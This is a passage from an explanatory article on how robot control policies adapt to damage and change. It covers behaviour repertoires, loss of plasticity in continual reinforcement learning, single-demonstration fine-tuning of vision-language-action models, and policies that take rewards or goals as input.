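A search for speed alone could have found the same gait and discarded it for a faster one. In many training set-ups it could not have reached that gait at all, because simulations of walking humanoids usually end a run and reset the robot when its torso drops below a certain height. Dharna and colleagues explain that this saves computing time and makes learning easier. Without the reset, ten good steps followed by a long spell of thrashing on the floor can produce a low total score, which then counts partly against the good steps.

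The reset also removes every gait that begins with a fall. When Batra and colleagues switched off the reset and ran a quality-diversity algorithm, the simulated humanoid dropped to the floor at once and pushed itself along with its hips. It held its torso and hands in the air, and its feet hardly touched the ground.

A humanoid with a broken ankle might need one of these gaits to reach its charger, even though few owners would normally want a robot to move that way. A policy trained with the reset has no experience of moving on the floor, because each practice run ended when the robot fell. Neither account reports trying these gaits on a physical robot.

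### Who chooses the descriptors

Someone has to decide in advance which differences between behaviours are worth keeping. The choice mattered little for the six-legged robot. Cully and colleagues tried ten other sets of descriptors, including the body's tilt and the energy used by each leg, and the median speed after 17 trials was at most 17% lower. With six descriptors drawn at random from a list of 63, it was only 4% lower. But all 63 were sensible measurements of walking, so the result does not show that any list would work.

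The arm coped less well with faults and handled two of them badly. Cully and colleagues attribute this to the simple choice of descriptors for its map, the two coordinates of the gripper's final position. The same choice let the map hold a movement for each of more than 11,000 positions, so the bin could stand at any of them.

The mug arm would benefit in the same way. A map of different routes to the point g would help if someone left a kettle in the way, but not if someone moved the shelf. A map of movements indexed by where the mug ends up would probably contain one that reaches the new shelf, which the robot could use once it was given the new position as its target. Choosing among stored policies for a new reward is a similar idea.

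Adding descriptors to cover more kinds of change quickly increases the computation needed. Six descriptors with five steps each make 15,625 cells, but twelve make about 244 million, six times the number of trials in the two-week run. *Generation of Diverse and Functional Robot Designs using Superquadrics Parametrisation and Quality-Diversity* (2026) says that MAP-Elites is well known for using data inefficiently and often needs a lot of computing power.

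Camera images make this worse, because nobody can build a grid with a dimension for every pixel. A person or a network first has to reduce the image to a few numbers, and behaviours that differ only in ways those numbers leave out end up in the same cell.

A robot can handle an object if it has a good model of that object. *QDTraj* (Kappel, Khoramshahi and colleagues, 2026) used MAP-Elites to find ways of moving doors, drawers and taps. Its descriptors are the three coordinates of the gripper when it takes hold, with the space divided into one-centimetre cubes. To test a grasp, the simulator loosens the arm's joints and moves the door directly. The door drags the gripper along, and the program records the gripper's path. The score is how far the door moves before the gripper loses its hold.

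The method found an average of 704 successful paths for each of 30 such movements on simulated household objects. Many must be near-duplicates, since two paths count as different if they start a centimetre apart, but some are not. In a test with a physical arm that could not reach a door's handle, the system chose a path that gripped the door above the handle, and it worked.

Kappel and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate physical model of the object, which scans do not always provide. The simulator also sometimes registers contacts that would not happen in reality. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot would have to build the model from its cameras before it could generate any alternatives.

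### Repertoires on physical robots

A map made in simulation suffers from the sim-to-real gap like any other policy. Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025) avoided the simulator in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* by training directly on a four-legged robot. Their system, URSA, collected five hours of data as the robot moved and did most of its practice in a world model trained on those data. A separate network produced the descriptors by compressing the joint angles and body height into two numbers, so nobody had to choose them by hand.

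The researchers then disabled joints and whole legs, and URSA searched its repertoire much as the six-legged robot had. It outperformed its rivals in three of five kinds of damage on the physical robot and five of nine in simulation. The physical results come from only two training runs. One rival, DOMiNiC, learns just eight gaits and requires each to be nearly as good as the best. When whole legs failed in simulation, those eight gaits were more useful than URSA's large repertoire.

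Grillotti and colleagues attribute part of this to URSA's design. A single network produces all of its gaits, so many of them rely on the same legs and fail together. The repertoire has 4,096 entries but probably far fewer independent alternatives. People still chose the network's inputs. If they had left out the rear leg joints, the robot would probably have learned less varied ways of using its rear legs.

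Other recent work also uses repertoires. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot discovered skills in simulation and then performed them in reality. *Multi-Task Optimization over Networks of Tasks* (2026) describes a method for finding places on a wall that a humanoid with a faulty leg can touch to regain its balance.

TeLAPA, from *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), keeps alternative policies for further learning as well as for acting. It trains a policy for each task in a sequence, then uses MAP-Elites to collect about 256 varied policies around it. When the task changes, it briefly tests stored policies and resumes training from a promising one. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting with Physics-Indexed Specialist Memory* (2026) points out that TeLAPA was tested only in simulation and was told when the task had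 changed. Its own system builds an archive while conditions are changing and files each specialist policy under the physics it detects.

### Whether broad training does the same job

A single network trained on broad data can also contain several ways of doing a task. Figure's Helix 2.5 sometimes changed its approach after a poor grasp, though nobody had built a grid of alternatives for it. Broad training has the better record for housework so far. It has worked from camera images in unfamiliar homes, while the repertoire methods have mostly handled walking or objects of known shape.

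However, a policy can contain an alternative and still fail to switch to it. RoboArena's strongest policy sometimes froze after a failed attempt, and the AI models in Xie and colleagues' trap tasks often retried an approach that could not work. Most broadly trained policies lack the two things the six-legged robot had, which were a separate estimate for each alternative and a rule that lowered the estimates after a failure.

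Broad training data may also leave out damage. Videos of people doing chores do not show how a robot should walk with a dead motor. Randomised simulation can include some faults, but only those an engineer thinks of. The six-legged robot, in contrast, recovered without having practised on any faults. Grillotti and colleagues compared URSA only with systems trained on the same robot, so it is unclear how a broadly trained walking policy would have done with the same broken legs.

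The two approaches can also be combined. Kappel and colleagues present their paths partly as demonstrations for training other policies. Those policies would otherwise learn from people, who nearly always open a door by its handle.

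## Why further training on the new problem can fail, and when it works

A robot with no stored alternative can keep training if a joint locks or the floor becomes slippery. Further training often fails to produce a policy that works in the new conditions, even though the old reward still describes what the owner wants and the same procedure produced the first policy.

Further training can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. Suppose the mug arm starts training to load a dishwasher. If it gets worse at shelving mugs, it is *forgetting* the old task. If it learns to load the dishwasher more slowly, or less well, than a new network would, this is *loss of plasticity*, a decline in the ability to learn. An engineer can check for forgetting by testing the arm on shelving mugs again, but checking for loss of plasticity requires training a second network from scratch to load the dishwasher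 and comparing the two.

Earlier training usually helps at first. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, taught an image classifier five kinds of object, then five more, and so on up to 100. They kept training it on the old kinds too, so forgetting played little part. Up to about 40 kinds, the network did better than one trained from scratch on the same images, but by 100 kinds its accuracy was 5% lower. Dohare and colleagues expect the effect to matter much less for a network that learns only a few tasks.

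### An ant on a changing floor

They found a far more severe failure in a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints. The ant earned reward for moving forward and lost some for large motor commands and hard contacts. After every 2 million time steps, the floor's friction jumped to a random value between 0.02 and 2. The reward formula stayed the same, but the fastest way of walking changed, so the ant had to relearn its gait.

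With standard PPO, the ant walked well until the friction first changed, and then did worse and worse. With the better methods, its score dropped at each change and then recovered.

The standard ant also failed when the floor's friction stayed constant. Its average score rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every run. It had forgotten a good gait and could not learn another, so it showed both problems. Researchers typically stop such experiments after about 3 million steps, which may be why the collapse had attracted little attention.

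### Dead units and growing weights

Dohare and colleagues examined the networks from the constant-friction runs. Most units had become dormant, and the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, had grown steadily.

A common type of unit outputs max(0, w·x + b), where x is its input and w and b are its weights. If a unit computes max(0, 2x − 3) and its inputs are between 0 and 1, its output is always 0, even after small changes to the 2 or the 3. Training changes a weight only if a small change would affect the result, so this unit keeps outputting 0. Large weights are a separate problem, because they often go with slower learning.

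Part of the trouble came from Adam, the method that PPO uses to decide how far to move each weight. It moves a weight by

η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of recent gradients (the pushes that training gives the weight), and v is a running average of their squares. By default, m covers roughly the last 10 updates and v roughly the last 1,000. Suppose the gradients have long been tiny and then become large and stay large. Ten updates later, m has reached 65% of its new level but √v only 10%, so the weight moves 6.5 times as far as it would once both averages had settled. If both averages cover about 100 updates, it moves only 0.3 times as far. Matching the two in this way delayed the ant's decline but did not prevent it.

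Dohare and colleagues' own remedy, *continual backpropagation*, keeps replacing the least useful units:

1. It tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer, with the running average u ← 0.99u + 0.01 × |h| × Σ|w_out|. Here h is the unit's output and w_out are its outgoing weights.
2. At each update, it marks a tiny fraction of the units for replacement, starting with those that have the lowest u. In the ant's network, this replaced about one of the 256 units in each layer every 40 updates.
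3. It gives each replacement random incoming weights, as at the start of training. The outgoing weights start at zero, so the new unit does not disturb the ant's gait.
4. It protects the new unit from replacement for 10,000 updates, so that the unit has time to become useful.

With this method and a mild penalty on large weights, the ant kept recovering from changes in friction. When the friction stayed constant, it was still improving after 50 million steps. A weight penalty alone also prevented the collapse, but it had to be so strong that the ant learned only a mediocre gait.

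### An ant that stopped experimenting

A later study gives a different explanation for the ant's collapse. PPO explores by adding random variation to the movement that the network proposes:

a = μ(s) + σε

Here μ(s) is the proposed movement in state s, ε is random noise, and σ sets the strength of the noise. Training also adjusts σ, often shrinking it as the policy improves. When σ is close to zero, the ant rarely tries anything but its usual gait.

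Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) show in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that a small σ also makes training unstable. The gradient for the network's weights is proportional to (a − μ)/σ². Since a − μ is typically about as large as σ, the gradient grows roughly as 1/σ. The curvature of the objective grows as 1/σ², so an adjustment that was safe earlier in training can now overshoot badly.

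They repeated the ant experiment 100 times and found that σ collapsed along with the reward. When they ran standard PPO but forced σ to follow the values it had taken in runs with a weight penalty, the ant did about as well as it had with the penalty. They then switched off the random variation and compared the finished policies. Those from continual backpropagation scored 20% lower than those from the other two methods, which reversed the original ranking.

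Grieco and colleagues conclude that σ alone can fully explain why the remedies work. This explanation is convincing for the ant, but Dohare and colleagues also found loss of plasticity in image classifiers, which have no σ. Stable training alone did not give the ant a high reward. When Grieco and colleagues lowered the learning rate in step with σ², the collapse disappeared, but the reward stayed slightly above 2,000, while other methods reached about 4,000.

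Resetting σ also helped a robot arm with seven joints. The researchers trained it in simulation to reach target positions, locked its base joint, and continued training. Policies with σ reset to its starting value solved the altered task within 100 rounds of training. On a real arm with the joint locked, one such policy averaged 0.045 over 50 targets, on a scale where a perfect reach scores 0.1. Policies trained without the reset averaged about −0.01. All the retraining was done in simulation, so somebody had to know which joint to lock there.

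Experiments with abrupt changes may also make the problem look worse than it would be in ordinary use. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, gave a network a series of image-labelling tasks with random labels. When the tasks switched abruptly, its accuracy fell from 100% to the level of guessing after 50 tasks. When each task blended into the next in 50 small steps, accuracy stayed nearly perfect. A robot joint wearing down is more like the gradual case, and a joint snapping is more like the abrupt one. But Dohare and colleagues also found loss of plasticity in a small test problem that changed slowly, so gradual change does not always prevent it.

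### Learning after a single change

A household robot is more likely to have one leg break than to encounter 50 new floors. In *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*, Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026) tested single changes like this in simulation. They took a four-legged robot that could already walk to a goal and trained it for another 500,000 steps under the usual conditions. Then they disabled one leg, moved the region where goals appeared, or changed the floor's friction, and continued training for 1.5 million more steps.

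PPO collects a batch of experience before each update. The alternative, *streaming* reinforcement learning, updates the network after every step and then discards the experience. This lets the robot respond quickly, but one misleading step can do a lot of damage, so the better streaming methods limit how far each update can move the weights. The table gives the best success rate at any test after the change, averaged over five training runs:

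| Training after the change | Disabled leg | Moved goals | Changed friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| PPO | 41% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Streaming with limited updates | 97% | 66% | 37% |
| Same, with layer normalisation | 86% | 85% | 68% |

Layer normalisation rescales the values inside the network, which helps keep its units responsive. PPO did somewhat better when the change came immediately rather than after 500,000 steps of further training, but it still reached only 49%, 9% and 4%. The friction results are weak evidence about real floors, because the reported new friction coefficient is −1.8 and no real floor has a negative one.

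These peaks also overstate how well the methods perform. The version with layer normalisation reached 85% with moved goals but averaged only 44% over the whole period. In a second task, where a simulated arm had to push a cube to a new goal, the success rate rose to 78% and then fell to around 20% as training continued. An engineer could save the best version, but finding it takes regular testing. Vitchutripop and colleagues ran 50 test episodes after every 10,000 training steps, which is easy in a simulator but would be slow with a robot in a kitchen.

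A simulated humanoid with stuck and stiff joints had to move a box between tables. Further training raised its success rate from 8% to a peak of 25%. The researchers attribute the small gain to the robot's many joints, since one step of experience gives only a noisy indication of how to change so many movements.

### When nearly every attempt fails

All these simulated robots received rewards for partial progress, such as getting closer to the goal. But partial progress is hard to measure outside a simulator, and rewarding only success brings back the problem of the untrained mug arm, which almost never received a reward.

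Suppose a robot arm loses 1 point for every step until it finishes its task. Every failed attempt of the same length gets the same score, whether the arm nearly grasped a mug or moved around on the other side of the counter, so the scores provide no basis for favouring one over the other in training.

Even a slightly better starting policy therefore gives the robot many more successes to learn from. In 350 attempts, a policy that succeeds 27% of the time produces about 95 successes, and one that succeeds 2% of the time produces about 7. At a success rate of one in a thousand, there is a 70% chance that all 350 attempts fail.

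### One demonstration, then practice

Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, overcame this with a single demonstration. Their method, MIDAS, starts from π0.5, the vision-language-action model that Physical Intelligence tested in unfamiliar homes. On the simulated tasks they chose, π0.5 never succeeded without further training. MIDAS then works as follows:

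1. It fine-tunes π0.5 on one successful demonstration of the new task. The model now usually goes to the right objects in the right order but often fumbles the grasp or the alignment.
2. It freezes the fine-tuned model, so that nothing in the later stages can change it.
3. It adds a small corrective network. The frozen model proposes the next ten movements, and the corrective network receives this proposal along with the model's internal summary of the camera images. It then outputs the movements that the robot will actually make.
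4. The frozen model controls the robot for the equivalent of about 200 full-length attempts. From these, the corrective network learns to reproduce the model's proposals, so that it does not begin with random movements. A second network, the *critic*, learns to predict how much reward will follow from a given movement.
5. The corrective network takes over. For each situation in a training batch, it suggests 16 alternatives, and MIDAS keeps the eight options that the critic rates highest. It adjusts these to raise the critic's rating further and trains the corrective network towards the best one.

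Throughout, MIDAS draws extra training examples from a separate store of successful attempts, because failures would otherwise swamp them.

These are the average success rates on two sets of simulated household tasks:

| Training on the new task | LIBERO-Long (10 tasks) | RoboCasa (3 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Copying one demonstration | 33.5% | 22.2% |
| Copying its own successes as well | 39.0% | 34.0% |
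| MIDAS | 91.2% | 89.3% |

On the hardest LIBERO task, putting two cans in a basket, success rose from 4% to 83%. Every method scored zero on a fourth RoboCasa task, loading a dishwasher and closing it, which is not included in the averages. That task takes more than twice as many steps as most of the others, and the only reward comes at the end.

The robot improved much less when it copied its own successes, because this mostly reinforced movements it already made. In one difficult situation that Kowshik and colleagues examined, the movement that worked was far from anything the fine-tuned model proposed. The critic could guide the robot to that movement because the critic had learned from failures as well as successes.

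The reward worked because a broadly trained model and one demonstration had already brought the robot close to success. Without the demonstration, success stayed at 0% throughout training. Learning also failed when the researchers replaced π0.5's internal summary of the images with an image network trained from scratch. A rival method from the same year, DICE-RL, also corrects a frozen policy and reached 89.3% on the LIBERO tasks, so the general approach seems to matter more than MIDAS's details.

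Another option is to collect more demonstrations. Copying five demonstrations, without any practice, gave an average of 78% on the same ten tasks. Where a person can easily steer the arm, four more demonstrations may be a better use of time than hundreds of practice attempts.

### Practice on physical robots

Kowshik and colleagues also tried MIDAS on a real two-armed robot, again with one demonstration per task. The robot practised each task about 350 times over five to six hours. Its success rate rose from 40% to 67% at putting two blocks in the correct containers, and from 27% to 80% at putting a knife and a doughnut on a plate. Each rate is based on 15 test runs. The first gain is only four more successes, so it is more likely than the second to be due to chance.

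Before each attempt, the objects had to be put back near their starting places. In a home, someone would have to take the doughnut off the plate 350 times. In a 2025 blog post on robots that practise in the real world, Zhang and Anwar call these resets an "elephant in the room". They hope robots will learn tasks that undo one another, so that unloading the plate could also count as practice.

The robot also needs a way to detect success. Nair and colleagues (2022) found that a learned reward carried over to new connectors more easily than the policy did. A plausible reason is that a fully inserted plug looks much the same whatever its shape, while the movement needed to insert it can vary a lot. When the reward carries over, a robot that fails at a new task can still detect when an attempt succeeds, which is enough for it to practise.

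Zhang and Anwar describe ReWiND, a system that uses five demonstrations per task and other robot recordings to learn to rate partial progress. It plays some of the videos backwards from partway through, so its reward model also trains on examples of lost progress. They report that an hour of practice on a real robot improved its policies fivefold.

Physical Intelligence used a method called RECAP to train its π*0.6 model, which controlled robots that folded laundry and made espresso. These results are still the strongest evidence that reward can improve a vision-language-action model on useful work. But RECAP also uses expert corrections, so the results do not show how much reward would help without them.

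### What the practice did not teach

Kowshik and colleagues then altered the LIBERO tasks after training had finished. Each cell gives the average success rate on the original tasks, followed by the rate on the altered ones:

| What changed | Tasks | After copying one demonstration | After MIDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, texture or size of objects | 5 | 39% → 31% | 89% → 82% |
| Wording of the instruction | 10 | 34% → 35% | 91% → 90% |
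| Objects moved by up to 5 cm | 3 | 13% → 10% | 86% → 64% |
| Objects moved by up to 20 cm | 3 | 13% → 2% | 86% → 14% |
| Shape of the object | 4 | 26% → 6% | 93% → 29% |
| A different kind of object | 1 | 37% → 0% | 99% → 2% |
| Two objects swapped | 5 | 39% → 0% | 89% → 0% |

The researchers credit the robustness to changes in appearance and wording to the original model's broad training, which covered many scenes and phrasings. The policies may also have tolerated new wording because each had trained on only one task, so it could ignore the instruction and still succeed, as other models did when given blank or nonsensical instructions.

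Swapping two objects reduced success to zero on all five tasks, both before and after the reward training. The reward was still right, because a mug on the correct plate counts as a success wherever the mug started. The robot failed because it had practised only with the objects near their original places, and the swap required movements it had never tried.

Training on a wider range of positions helped when the objects were moved shorter distances. The researchers gradually increased how far the objects could be from their usual places as the robot continued training. With two coffee pots up to 10 centimetres out of place, success rose from 23% to 75%, about the same as a policy that had copied 50 human demonstrations. With two cans, it rose only from 14% to 29%, compared with 69% for the policy that had copied 50 demonstrations.

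The variety of the runs mattered more than their number. When Kowshik and colleagues trained the original model on 50 successful runs by the MIDAS robot, the resulting model handled moved objects worse than MIDAS did. The human demonstrations had covered a wider range of positions than those runs.

### What happens to the old skill

Good results on a new task don't show how much of its earlier ability a robot has lost. Vitchutripop and colleagues measured how well their robots adapted to a broken leg, but not how well the adapted robots would perform if the leg were repaired. MIDAS's tests covered the new tasks and altered versions of them, but not the other tasks π0.5 could already do.

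The old skill seems to be fragile. Vitchutripop and colleagues' methods for the arm and the humanoid tended to fail during the first 500,000 steps, before anything had changed, until the researchers extensively retuned the size of the updates. In the walking tests, continual backpropagation's performance dropped the most during that period, but it was also the first to recover after the goals moved. Replacing units probably makes a network quicker both to get worse and to improve.

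Methods that preserve plasticity don't necessarily prevent forgetting. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that a different type of unit helped networks keep learning, but new learning still interfered with what they had already learned. *Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* (2026) reports that continual backpropagation generally brought no improvement on simulated movement tasks, and suggests that retaining earlier learning was the harder problem on those tasks.

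Freezing most of the system, as MIDAS does during practice, limits the damage. An engineer can remove the corrective network and get the fine-tuned model back unchanged. The earlier fine-tuning does alter π0.5, so the engineer also has to keep a copy of the original. A robot with 20 such adaptations would need a way to choose which one to load, and loading the wrong one could leave it as stuck as before.

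## Policies that can be given a new reward or instruction

Engineers can train a single policy that receives the objective as an input, alongside its camera images and joint readings, so they don't have to keep a separate adaptation for every task. The owner can then change the objective without changing the network.

If the mug arm received the shelf's position, g, as an input, whoever moved the shelf could give it the new one.

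### Giving the robot a target

A *goal-conditioned* policy chooses its action from the state and a goal, and the goal varies from one training attempt to the next. *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes simulated tasks for such policies, in which an arm with seven joints has to push a box across a table, hit a puck so that it slides to a spot beyond the arm's reach, or lift a box to a point on or above the table. The goal is the object's target position, given as three coordinates. At every step the reward is 0 if the object is within five centimetres of that position and −1 otherwise.

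An untrained arm fails at almost every attempt. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way to learn from these failures. Suppose the arm has 50 steps to put a mug on the shelf, but drops it on the counter after step 30, at a point h. Every step earns a reward of −1, for a total of −50. The method then stores the attempt a second time, with h as the goal. The last 20 steps now earn 0, the total is −30, and the arm has an example of how to bring a mug to h.

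The relabelled example is valid because the mug would have fallen the same way whichever goal the arm was pursuing. *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026) explains that relabelling makes rare rewards frequent, so the learner finds out what its actions do even if it never completes the original task.

Andrychowicz and colleagues tested the method on pushing, sliding, and picking up and placing objects, rewarding only success. They found that relabelling was crucial to learning these tasks. Policies trained in simulation then completed the task on a physical robot.

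Relabelling doesn't help if the arm never touches the mug, because every substitute goal is then the mug's starting position. The goals also have to vary in training. An arm that practised with only one shelf position could ignore the goal input and still score perfectly, just as some vision-language-action models ignore their instructions. A goal given as three coordinates also specifies only where the mug should end up, so an owner can't use it to ask for the mug to be washed or carried more gently.

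### Separating what happens from what it is worth

An owner may want to change the balance between the terms of a walking robot's reward, for instance to save energy when the battery is low. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a robot can adjust to this without retraining if its reward is a weighted sum:

rₜ = w · φₜ

The *features* φₜ are measurements of step t, such as the distance covered and the energy used. The weights w set how much each one is worth. A policy's value, Q, is the discounted reward it can expect after taking action a in state s. Since the weights are the same at every step, they can come outside the average:

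Q(s, a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φₜ ] = w · E[ Σₜ γᵗφₜ ] = w · ψ(s, a)

The numbers in ψ are the policy's *successor features*. Each is the total of one feature that the robot can expect in future. They depend on how the robot moves but not on the weights. The robot can learn them with ordinary reinforcement learning methods by treating each feature as a reward.

Suppose a robot knows two gaits and its reward is w₁ × distance − w₂ × energy. Gait A has an expected distance of 10 and an expected energy use of 8. Gait B is slower but uses less energy, with an expected distance of 6 and an expected energy use of 2.

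| Weights for distance and energy | Score of gait A | Score of gait B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0.5 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| 1 and 1.5 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 6 − 3 = 3 |

When the owner raises the weight on energy from 0.5 to 1.5, the robot recalculates the two scores and switches to gait B at once. The gaits score the same at a weight of 2/3, and gait B scores higher above that. A robot trained only on the original weights would have learned gait A and would keep using it, even though that gait now scores −2.

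The robot can also switch policies partway through a run. At each step, it can compare every available action under every stored policy and take the one with the highest estimated value. Barreto and colleagues prove that this scores at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below the best stored policy, where ε is the largest error in the estimated values. If one gait is better on flat ground and the other on slopes, the combination can beat both. But with γ = 0.99, even an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 2 points, twice the difference between gaits A and B under the first weights.

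If nobody supplies the new weights, the robot can estimate them with a simple fit to the rewards it receives. Barreto and colleagues tested the approach on a series of navigation tasks and a simulated two-joint arm, and it did significantly better than the alternatives.

The method assumes that only the reward changes. If a leg breaks, gait A may no longer cover a distance of 10, and the robot has to learn the gait's successor features again. The robot can also choose only from the gaits it has stored. With weights of 1 and 4, gait A scores −22 and gait B scores −2. Standing still would be better than either, but a robot with only these two gaits would keep walking.

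The features also limit which rewards the robot can be given. Suppose the owner wants the robot to be quiet at night, and gait A makes 1 unit of noise while gait B, with its many short steps, makes 7. If each unit of noise subtracts a point and the other weights are 1 and 0.5, gait A scores 5 and gait B scores −2. But noise is not one of the robot's features, so the robot has no estimate of how much noise either gait makes, and no setting of its two weights can express the request. If the owner raised the weight on energy, hoping for a gentler walk, the result would be gait B, which is noisier.

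*Successor Feature Representations* (2021) stresses that the method gives good estimates only for rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. Even if motor power is a feature, a penalty on its square would not fit unless the square was a feature too. Barreto and colleagues point out that any reward fits if the reward itself is one of the features, but the designer would have to think of that reward before training.

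### Many rewards from one run

Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, replace the library of policies with one network that receives the reward's weights as an input. Training works like this:

1. The robot always acts under its main reward. It stores each step with the separate parts of that reward, such as speed and effort, and not only the total.
2. For each stored step in a training batch, the program picks a set of weights. About half the time it uses the main ones, and otherwise it multiplies each weight by a random factor between 0.25 and 4.
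3. It calculates what the step would have earned under those weights.
4. It trains the policy and the critic on that reward, with the weights as part of their input.

Suppose the reward is the weighted distance minus the weighted energy use, and the robot covers a distance of 0.2 and uses 0.1 units of energy in one step. That step earns 0.15 under weights of 1 and 0.5, and 0.05 under weights of 1 and 1.5. Recalculating the reward takes almost no time and requires no further movement. This recalculation extends hindsight relabelling from the target to the whole reward. The reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum, and its parts can also be multiplied together.

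A second version takes the alternative rewards from other tasks for the same body, such as standing or walking when the main task is running. The network receives a learned code for each task.

Training on other rewards helped even with the main one. Nauman and colleagues compared robots with and without the method on 23 simulated tasks learned one at a time and 33 learned in groups, and the method generally made learning more efficient. They suggest the extra rewards work like varied training images, which discourage a network from fitting one version of an image too closely. When they mixed the rewards the same way but removed the reward weights from the input, performance fell by up to 40%.

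The weights also controlled behaviour after training. Changing only this input altered the running speed of a simulated cheetah, the standing height of a one-legged hopper and the effort of a walking humanoid. The results were comparable to those of a system that had collected experience under every reward. However, the network had already trained on the alternative rewards, using steps recorded under the main reward.

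Switching between whole tasks was harder. Nauman and colleagues trained humanoids on each of eight tasks and then moved them to each of the other seven. For the best pairs, the robot reached up to 40% of the optimal score with no further training and up to 90% after another 250,000 steps. Other pairs benefited much less, partly because some tasks had obstacles the policy received no information about.

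The stored steps limit what the method can teach. A robot that only runs has few recordings of crouching, so it learns little about how to crouch from recalculating their rewards. Nauman and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that nobody has a principled way to predict which rewards will help one another. They tested the method only in simulation. The method still can't teach a robot to be quiet unless someone records noise as one of the parts.

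### A humanoid that accepts a reward as a prompt

*Forward-backward representations* learn the features from experience, so the designer doesn't have to list them. They start from a prediction of where the robot will spend its time. Suppose a robot that bends its knees now can expect to spend 8 of the next 10 steps crouching and 2 standing, while one that keeps its legs straight can expect to spend 1 crouching and 9 standing. If the reward is 1 per step of crouching, bending is worth 8 and staying straight is worth 1. If the reward is for standing instead, the same predictions give values of 2 and 9.

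A real humanoid has far too many states for such a table, so two networks compress it. The forward network, F, describes where an action leads under a given behaviour, and the backward network, B, describes a state as a place to end up. Each outputs a list of numbers, and the prediction is

M(s′ | s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) ρ(s′)

Here M is the discounted time that the robot can expect to spend in state s′, ρ(s′) is how common that state is in its stored experience, and z is a list of numbers that selects the behaviour. The value of an action under any reward r is the sum of M × r over all the states. F doesn't depend on s′, so it comes outside the sum:

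Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = average of r(s′)B(s′) over the stored states

During training, the policy learns to choose actions that maximize F·z for many values of z. After training, a person can write a new reward, and a program uses it to score a sample of stored states and averages to get z_r. The policy takes z_r as input and immediately acts on the new reward. To request a pose, the program sets z to B of that pose.

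This worked for simple bodies before it worked for humanoids. According to *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), a complex and unstable body rarely produces useful experience when it explores without a task. The paper's method therefore also uses recordings of human motion to guide a simulated humanoid towards human-like behaviour. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) then brought the approach to a real robot, a Unitree G1 with 29 joints. Its network trained in simulation with varied masses and friction, using 40 recordings of human movement, each several minutes long. Training rewarded the network for moving like a person and penalised unsafe movements, but did not reward any particular task.

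On the physical robot, one network then followed written rewards for walking at a chosen speed, raising the arms, crouching and sitting. Adding two rewards combined the behaviours, so the robot walked backwards with its arms raised. When someone pushed it hard while it held its arms out to the sides, it drew them in, took several quick steps, slowed down and returned to the pose. After someone dragged it to the floor, it stood up again. Throughout, it was given only the z for that pose, with no separate command to step or get up.

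These physical tests were demonstrations on selected tasks, without success rates. In simulation, Li and colleagues compared the network with an idealised version that had complete information and was trained with fixed physics. The usable version was 2% worse at copying movements, 11% worse at reaching poses and 26% worse at following rewards. One likely reason is that the average for z_r comes from a limited sample of states. For one reward, a few samples gave very poor behaviour even though the reward was the same.

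Searching for a better z can help when a robot's body changes. With four kilograms attached to its torso, the robot lost its balance on one leg and hit something within five seconds. The researchers then adjusted z through practice in a simulator, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds with its network unchanged.

The robot can still only act on rewards about things its networks represent. Its training covered the positions and speeds of its own body, so a reward for setting the feet down slowly might make it quieter. It could not act on a reward for putting a mug on a shelf, because its state does not include mugs or shelves. Li and colleagues also note that its behaviours depend on the movements in the training recordings.

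### Instructions that include how well to do the job

Few owners will want to write reward functions, but most can describe a chore. Earlier vision-language-action models received a short instruction that named the task and left out how to do it. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, a 2026 model from Physical Intelligence, added much more detail to that input. A prompt can contain:

- the task and the current step, such as "peel vegetables" and "pick up the peeler"
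- pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later, which a second model generates
- the desired speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot is making a mistake
- whether to control the joints or the position of the gripper

The labels for speed, quality and mistakes let the model learn from poor examples. Its training data included clumsy demonstrations and failed attempts by earlier models, as well as videos of people. A model that copies all of these without labels tends to blend good and bad ways of doing a task. A model trained with the labels can learn what each kind of attempt looks like, and the user can ask for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fastest recorded. The model was also trained with parts of the prompt left out at random, so it can work with whichever parts the user supplies.

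Ai and colleagues tested this on folding T-shirts and shorts. They trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations, and on all of them. Adding the poorer demonstrations could make a model trained without labels worse, while a model trained with labels kept improving.

The quality score makes part of the objective an input, much as the weights do in reward-conditioned learning, although π0.7 was trained by copying recorded attempts and had no reward formula. Reward still influenced it indirectly, because some of those attempts came from π*0.6, which was trained with reward. Without task-specific training, π0.7 matched the specialised versions of π*0.6 at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes.

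π0.7 also followed instructions that went against its training data. The demonstrations always showed rubbish going into the bin and dishes into a tub, but π0.7 did much better than earlier models when told to put rubbish in the tub and dishes in the bin. It was also better at moving food from a microwave to a fridge when the demonstrations only showed food going from the fridge to the microwave, but this improvement depended on the generated pictures.

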